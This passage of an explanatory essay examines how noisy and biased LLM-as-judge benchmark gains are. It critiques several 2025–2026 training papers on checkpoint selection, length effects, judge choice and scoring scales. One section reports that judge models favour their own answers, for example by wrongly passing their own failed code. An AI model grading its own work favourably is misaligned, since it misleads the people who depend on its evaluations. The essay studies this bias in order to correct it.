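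In the essay example, a corrected test with 30 human grades per topic gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the test with 300 random samples of essays for the human grades, and it found a difference in 5% of the samples, about the rate expected by chance.

The method removes bias, but detecting small gains takes many human grades. With a ρ² of 0.4, even an unlimited number of judge grades makes each human grade only as informative as 1.67 human grades used alone. Under the earlier assumptions, confirming a one-point gain in human preference would still take about 11,800 prompts with human grades. A developer who only wants to know which model GPT-4 Turbo prefers doesn't need the correction, but most papers make broader claims than that.

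### Picking the best of many results

Developers usually save many checkpoints, or versions of the model from different stages of training. If they test all of them on the benchmark and report the best, chance alone produces a gain. At a 50% win rate on 805 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, equally good checkpoints scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. The best of them will look better than an equally good comparison model by this much on average:

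| Checkpoints tested | Average false gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 2.3 points |

Neighbouring checkpoints are often more alike than this, which makes the false gain smaller. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes the false gain. Another option is to average scores over several checkpoints. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on a set of 500 programming tasks at a single checkpoint, and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

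Choosing among instructions carries the same risk. In Arawjo's example with eight instructions and 20 messages, the highest-scoring instruction was an inferior one 43% of the time.

Testing on many benchmarks creates a similar problem. If a method has no effect and a paper tests it on 11 independent benchmarks, there is a 43% chance that at least one result will look significant at the 0.05 level. Holm's correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. *evalci* can apply either method to every comparison a researcher ran, including those left out of the paper.

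### Two published tables of gains

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, propose a change to SimPO, the training method from the earlier AlpacaEval examples. SimPO learns from every token of a better and a worse answer, while ConfPO learns only from tokens that the model considered relatively unlikely. These are ConfPO's gains over SimPO in percentage points:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
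|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | +1.8 | +3.3 | +3.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +2.1 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | +1.3 | +7.0 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The paper lists standard errors of 1.5 to 1.7 points for these raw win rates. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, a gain must exceed roughly 3 points to be significant. The 7-point gain would be significant even without pairing. But the answers grew from 1,901 to 2,885 characters, and length control reduces the gain to 1.3 points. The judge did prefer the new answers, but probably for their length. The 3.3-point gain is borderline because it would not be significant at a correlation of 0.4.

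None of the length-controlled gains individually exceeds the noise if their errors are similar to those of the raw win rates. All four are positive, which is mildly encouraging. Their average is 1.4 points, with an interval of about ±1.6 points if the four results are independent.

The Arena-Hard gains are hard to judge from the paper's intervals because it reports the same one for ConfPO, 15.1% to 18.0%, in all four settings, although three of the scores lie outside it. This looks like a copying error. By the formula for 500 prompts, the 3.1-point gain is about at the threshold and the other gains are below it.

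The comparison may also favour ConfPO because the team tuned it, trying three values of one setting and six of another, but trained SimPO with the settings from the original SimPO paper. The ConfPO paper doesn't explain how the team chose the best settings. If they used AlpacaEval 2, picking the best of 18 equally good versions would add about two points by chance, roughly as much as the largest length-controlled gain.

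Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, report more convincing gains. Their method, TCR, adds a reward for reasoning that covers the points on a checklist written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 compared models trained with and without this reward on three sets of prompts, 480 in total. The gain is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

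| Starting model | Average gain over the three sets | 95% interval, all prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +8.6 | 0.2 to 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +10.9 | 1.9 to 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +9.3 | 0.6 to 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.7 | −0.6 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | +7.8 | −1.5 to 14.6 |

These gains look smaller as win rates. If ties count as half a win, a gain of 8.6 on this scale is a win rate of 54.3%, which is 4.3 points above an even result.

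Three of the five intervals narrowly exclude zero. Judging from the interval widths, the clearest result, Qwen2.5 7B, has a p-value of about 0.015. Holm's correction multiplies this by five, to 0.075, so none of the five gains is individually significant after correction.

Together, however, the five results are good evidence that the method helps. The midpoints of their intervals average 8.0, and if the results were independent, the interval on that average would be about ±3.5. The models answered the same prompts, so their errors may be correlated, but the interval would stay above zero even at a correlation of 0.3. A lucky training seed is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to help in five separate comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a second judge on the smallest set of prompts, also preferred the TCR version of all five models.

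The AlpacaEval 2 results for the same models are much weaker. The length-controlled gains are all below two points, and Llama 3.1 8B's is almost zero. The paper gives no intervals for these gains, and with 805 prompts, the benchmark can barely detect gains of that size, if at all.

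## Comparing gains across papers and benchmarks

Gains in different papers may not be comparable, even when they are well above the noise. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained Apertus-70B, a fully open model, on medical questions and answers, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. In the same year, Rezaei and colleagues raised the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-7B from 23.5% to 30.1%. The larger gain in *MeditronFO* is not good evidence that its training works better, because different judges graded the answers, the models started 16 points apart, and one team used all 5,000 conversations while the other used 300.

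### What has to match

Comparing judged scores across papers requires the same version of the same judge model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays in Portuguese and English. The average grade shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge became unavailable during the study, so nobody could repeat its grades. Sunkavalli recommends regularly regrading a fixed set of answers to detect such shifts, and 20 essays were enough to catch four of the five.

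Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. In Yorke's test, shortening them moved an Arena-Hard score by about four points. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the ranking of judges from strictest to most lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

Win rates are comparable only if they were measured against the same baseline model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard v2 and found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The strongest and weakest models made poor baselines, presumably because nearly every other model loses to the strongest and beats the weakest. Scores must also come from the same version of the benchmark, as the two versions of Arena-Hard showed.

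Changing the length penalty can erase a gain. Apertus-70B's answers grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters with training. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues subtracted 1.47 points per 500 extra characters, which reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. That is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, but its rate for the full HealthBench, 2.99 points, would turn the gain into a loss of about one point.

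Sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum answer length and the amount of reasoning. In OpenAI's own evaluation, gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% on HealthBench with low reasoning effort and 57.6% with high reasoning effort, with no additional training.

Finally, the untrained model's score affects how much it can gain, and it can be misleading. On HealthBench Hard, the smaller Apertus-8B went from 0.0% to 15.7%, but its true gain was larger because the scoring program had raised a negative starting score to zero. A low starting score can also reflect a formatting problem. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the scoring program couldn't read 40.7% of EuroLLM-22B's answers before training and 2.0% after, which accounts for most of a 16-point gain.

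### One model, three judges

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, as their judge instead of HealthBench's usual GPT-4.1. To see how much this mattered, they tested gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published scores with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also had a third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade the answers. All these scores are for low reasoning effort:

| Judge | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
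|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

As a grader, Gemma gave scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on Hard, but 6.4 points lower on Consensus. It was therefore more lenient on specific criteria and stricter on the broad ones that make up Consensus.

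Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that no single constant can correct for the change of judge. Subtracting 6.9 points would make the full scores match but would leave the Hard score 4.7 points too high and the Consensus score 13.3 points too low.

The difference from GPT-4.1's scores may reflect the answers as well as the judge, because OpenAI's judge graded a different set of answers by the same model. The team attributes the difference to the judge, since the team's low-effort answers scored higher on the full benchmark and on Hard than OpenAI's high-effort ones. Comparing Gemma and Qwen shows the judge's effect more clearly because both graded the same answers. The gap between their scores also varied, from 5.9 points on Consensus to 15.8 on Hard.

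A judge's leniency also varies by task. Gemma-4-31B was the strictest of three judges on Consensus, but in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), it gave higher average grades than four other judges on every quality they rated.

The offset between graders cancels out of a gain only if it is the same before and after training, and it may not be, because training changes which criteria a model meets. Suppose that Gemma grades an untrained model 7 points higher than GPT-4.1 does, and the trained model 9 points higher because its answers contain more specific details. A 10-point gain with Gemma would then be an 8-point gain with GPT-4.1.

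### When a ranking survives a change of judge

A ranking stays the same if the offset differs between models by less than their scores do. Large leads are therefore fairly safe. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had three judges compare each trained model with its untrained version on 516 clinical questions. These are the trained models' win rates:

| Trained model | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
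|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 89.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.0% | 49.8% | 66.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 50.5% | 34.2% | 70.7% |

All three judges clearly preferred the trained Apertus-70B. For EuroLLM-9B, the results showed a large improvement with one judge, a large decline with another and no difference with the third. The 95% intervals for the improvement and the decline both exclude 50%, so a statistically significant result with one judge may not hold with another.

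*Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models personalise their answers, compared its original judge with a new one on 11 models. The new judge gave most models lower scores on answerable questions. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.91 for calibrated accuracy but only 0.66 for recall on answerable questions. A program graded the unanswerable questions under both judges, which may have helped keep the calibrated accuracy ranking stable.

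Human grades can help when rankings disagree. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes cases where GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts ranked models in a different order than Chatbot Arena votes did. Correcting the verdicts with a small set of human votes brought the ranking closer to the Arena order.

### Judges that favour their own answers

An offset is especially likely to vary between models when one of them is the judge. Pombal and colleagues compared individual judges' HealthBench scores with those from a majority vote of five judges. After adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness, they found that it scored its own answers 4.6 points too high and Gemma 3 27B's 2.6 points too low. Using GPT-5 as the judge would therefore add about seven points to its lead over Gemma.

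Ansari and colleagues measured this in the same September 2026 study that linked longer medical answers to higher grades. Its eight models, from four companies, also ranked all eight answers to each of the 620 questions, without seeing who had written them and in random order. For each answer, the team compared its own model's ranking with the other judges' rankings:

Self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

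If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is three positions. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. Self-preference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding the models' names didn't reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them on 200 of the questions. Removing the grading criteria didn't reduce it either. Average self-preference was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

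The models gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4, but the correct ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, so the judges can't all be right. An individual judge could still have good reasons to rank its own answer higher, and the planned review by physicians was incomplete.

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several companies but didn't test how well this works. Based on their figures, counting all eight judges' rankings equally would reduce the models' average bias towards their own answers from 1.22 positions to about 0.15, because each model contributes only one eighth of its own result. The remaining bias can still change the order in close comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 4.39, but without their own votes the figures would be about 4.67 and 4.47. Excluding a model's own vote is therefore better than averaging it with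 the others. Excluding all judges from the same company would be safer still, because judges also favoured answers from their own company's models.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of judges from five model families that decided by majority vote. On programming tasks, GPT-5 judging alone was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. With the panel, the ratio fell to about 4. On IFEval's criteria, it fell from 1.47 to 1.10, a change that could be due to chance. Majority voting can't remove mistakes that most of the judges make, and the judges' errors overlapped more than chance would explain.

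### Three points of what?

Even with the same judge, a three-point gain means different things on different measures. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 prompts with 20 criteria each:

- On a win rate, the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's on three more prompts. The new answers may be slightly better or much better.
- On a criterion pass rate, the answers meet 60 more of the 2,000 criteria.
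- On a task pass rate, three more answers meet every criterion. If each was one criterion short before, this takes only three more criteria, or 0.15 points of the criterion pass rate.

As with the rubrics in ComplexConstraints, meeting the 60 extra criteria could raise the number of answers that meet all their criteria by a lot or not at all. The effect on the win rate depends on how close the model's answers were to the baseline's and on whether the judge favors answers that meet those criteria, so no general formula converts one measure into another.

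### Three common scales

Dividing a gain by its standard error puts any two gains on the same scale, but the result measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the improvement. Suppose the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 50 points across prompts. A two-point gain is then 0.9 standard errors with 500 prompts and 2.8 with 5,000, although the improvement is the same.

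Another option is the share of remaining errors that training removed:

Share of errors removed = gain ÷ (100 − starting score)

Measured by the share of errors removed, a rise from 90% to 95% (half the errors) is larger than one from 40% to 50% (a sixth). This comparison makes sense if 100% is attainable, but it often isn't when experts disagree or the judge makes mistakes. If the real ceiling is 80%, a rise from 70% to 75% closes half the remaining distance rather than a sixth. The measure makes little sense for win rates, because losing to a strong baseline isn't necessarily an error.

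A gain can also be expressed as a share of the distance between two known models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that their training closed 40% of the gap between Apertus-70B and MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, on an average of five benchmarks. If a judge scores every model too high or too low by the same amount, that error cancels out on this scale. But the result depends on the benchmark and the reference model. On HealthBench alone, the same training closed 64% of the gap, or 37% after the team's length adjustment. The scale fails when the two models have similar scores. On HealthBench, Gemma-3-27B was 0.6 points ahead of MedGemma before the team's training, so there was no gap to close.

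The score gap between two known models is usually the most useful scale for comparing gains across papers, provided that both papers include those models and the gap is large.

### Reading Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation

A June 2026 paper by Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI shows how these problems arise in practice. Their method trains the model without a judge. The model answers a prompt, while a frozen copy of the original model is given the same prompt and its rubric. At each token, training moves the model's predictions closer to the copy's, to teach the model to answer as it would if it could see the rubric.

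The team compared this with GRPO, the standard method, in which GPT-4o-mini graded 16 answers per prompt. They tested four starting models on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, on HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers to 300 prompts from each. The table gives the self-distillation results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column uses the untrained Qwen3-8B, from the same paper, as the stronger reference model.

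| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain | Errors removed | Distance to Qwen3-8B covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 25.1% | 37.0% | 11.9 points | 16% | 84% |
| HealthBench | 23.5% | 30.1% | 6.6 points | 9% | 41% |
| RubricHub, science | 32.4% | 35.9% | 3.5 points | 5% | 26% |
| ResearchQA | 59.6% | 68.2% | 8.6 points | 21% | 87% |

The largest gain in points is on RubricHub's medical prompts, but ResearchQA has the largest gain on both other scales. The paper's results therefore don't show where training helped most, even though one judge graded everything.

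The paper doesn't give standard errors for these gains. The intervals in *MeditronFO* imply that HealthBench scores have a standard deviation of about 36 points across conversations. With 300 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, the 95% interval on a difference would be about ±4 points. The 6.6-point gain is larger than this margin. The 3.5-point science gain would fall within it if RubricHub scores vary as much, but all four models improved on the science prompts, by 2.4 to 4.3 points. Across all models and benchmarks, 15 of 16 scores rose and one stayed the same, so the claim that self-distillation raises rubric scores holds.

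The claim that self-distillation matches GRPO holds only roughly. Its medical gains averaged 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO, but it gained more than GRPO on RubricHub (8.8 vs. 7.1) and less on HealthBench (3.4 vs. 4.8). HealthBench is the more independent test, because the team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 300 RubricHub prompts on which they reported results.

Rezaei and colleagues treat differences below one point as ties, partly because three training runs of one model varied by only about 0.4 points. The 0.4 points don't include variation from the choice of prompts, so a single difference of two or three points is also uncertain. Whether self-distillation matches GRPO also depends on the judge used to train GRPO. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, GRPO reached 39.2% on the science prompts, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation.

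GPT-5.4 found fewer false medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench answers after self-distillation than after GRPO. It extracted the claims and checked them without consulting any sources. At the last checkpoint tested, the answers contained an average of 17 false claims after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation, compared with 5 before training. These counts may be inaccurate, but self-distillation probably did lead to fewer false claims than GRPO, because the same model checked both and the difference is large.

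The paper's estimate that self-distillation captured about 20% of the benefit of seeing the rubric is less secure, because it compares scores from different prompts and graders. The benefit, about 45 points on medical prompts, was measured on 4,000 training prompts that GPT-5.4-mini graded. The gain from self-distillation was measured on 300 other prompts that GPT-5.4, a stricter grader, scored. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.0% in the first set-up and 25.1% in the second. The error may still be small, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel found a benefit of about 50 points for the same model.

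Mahmoud and colleagues' study also allows an unusually close comparison with Rezaei and colleagues', because both trained the same model on the same medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and their model's HealthBench score rose by about 8 points at its best. Rezaei and colleagues' GRPO run gained 9.4 points. The two results agree within the noise, although different judges graded the tests. Apertus-70B's 10-point gain can't be compared as closely because it came from a different setup.

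To compare self-distillation with GRPO properly, a reader would need each model's score on every prompt, several training runs of both methods, and checkpoints chosen on separate prompts. Length-adjusted scores would also help, because GRPO's answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long for the Qwen2.5 models. To compare either method with *MeditronFO*, one judge would have to grade answers from both papers' trained and untrained models on the same HealthBench conversations. The result would still compare two complete training projects, because the starting models and training data also differ.
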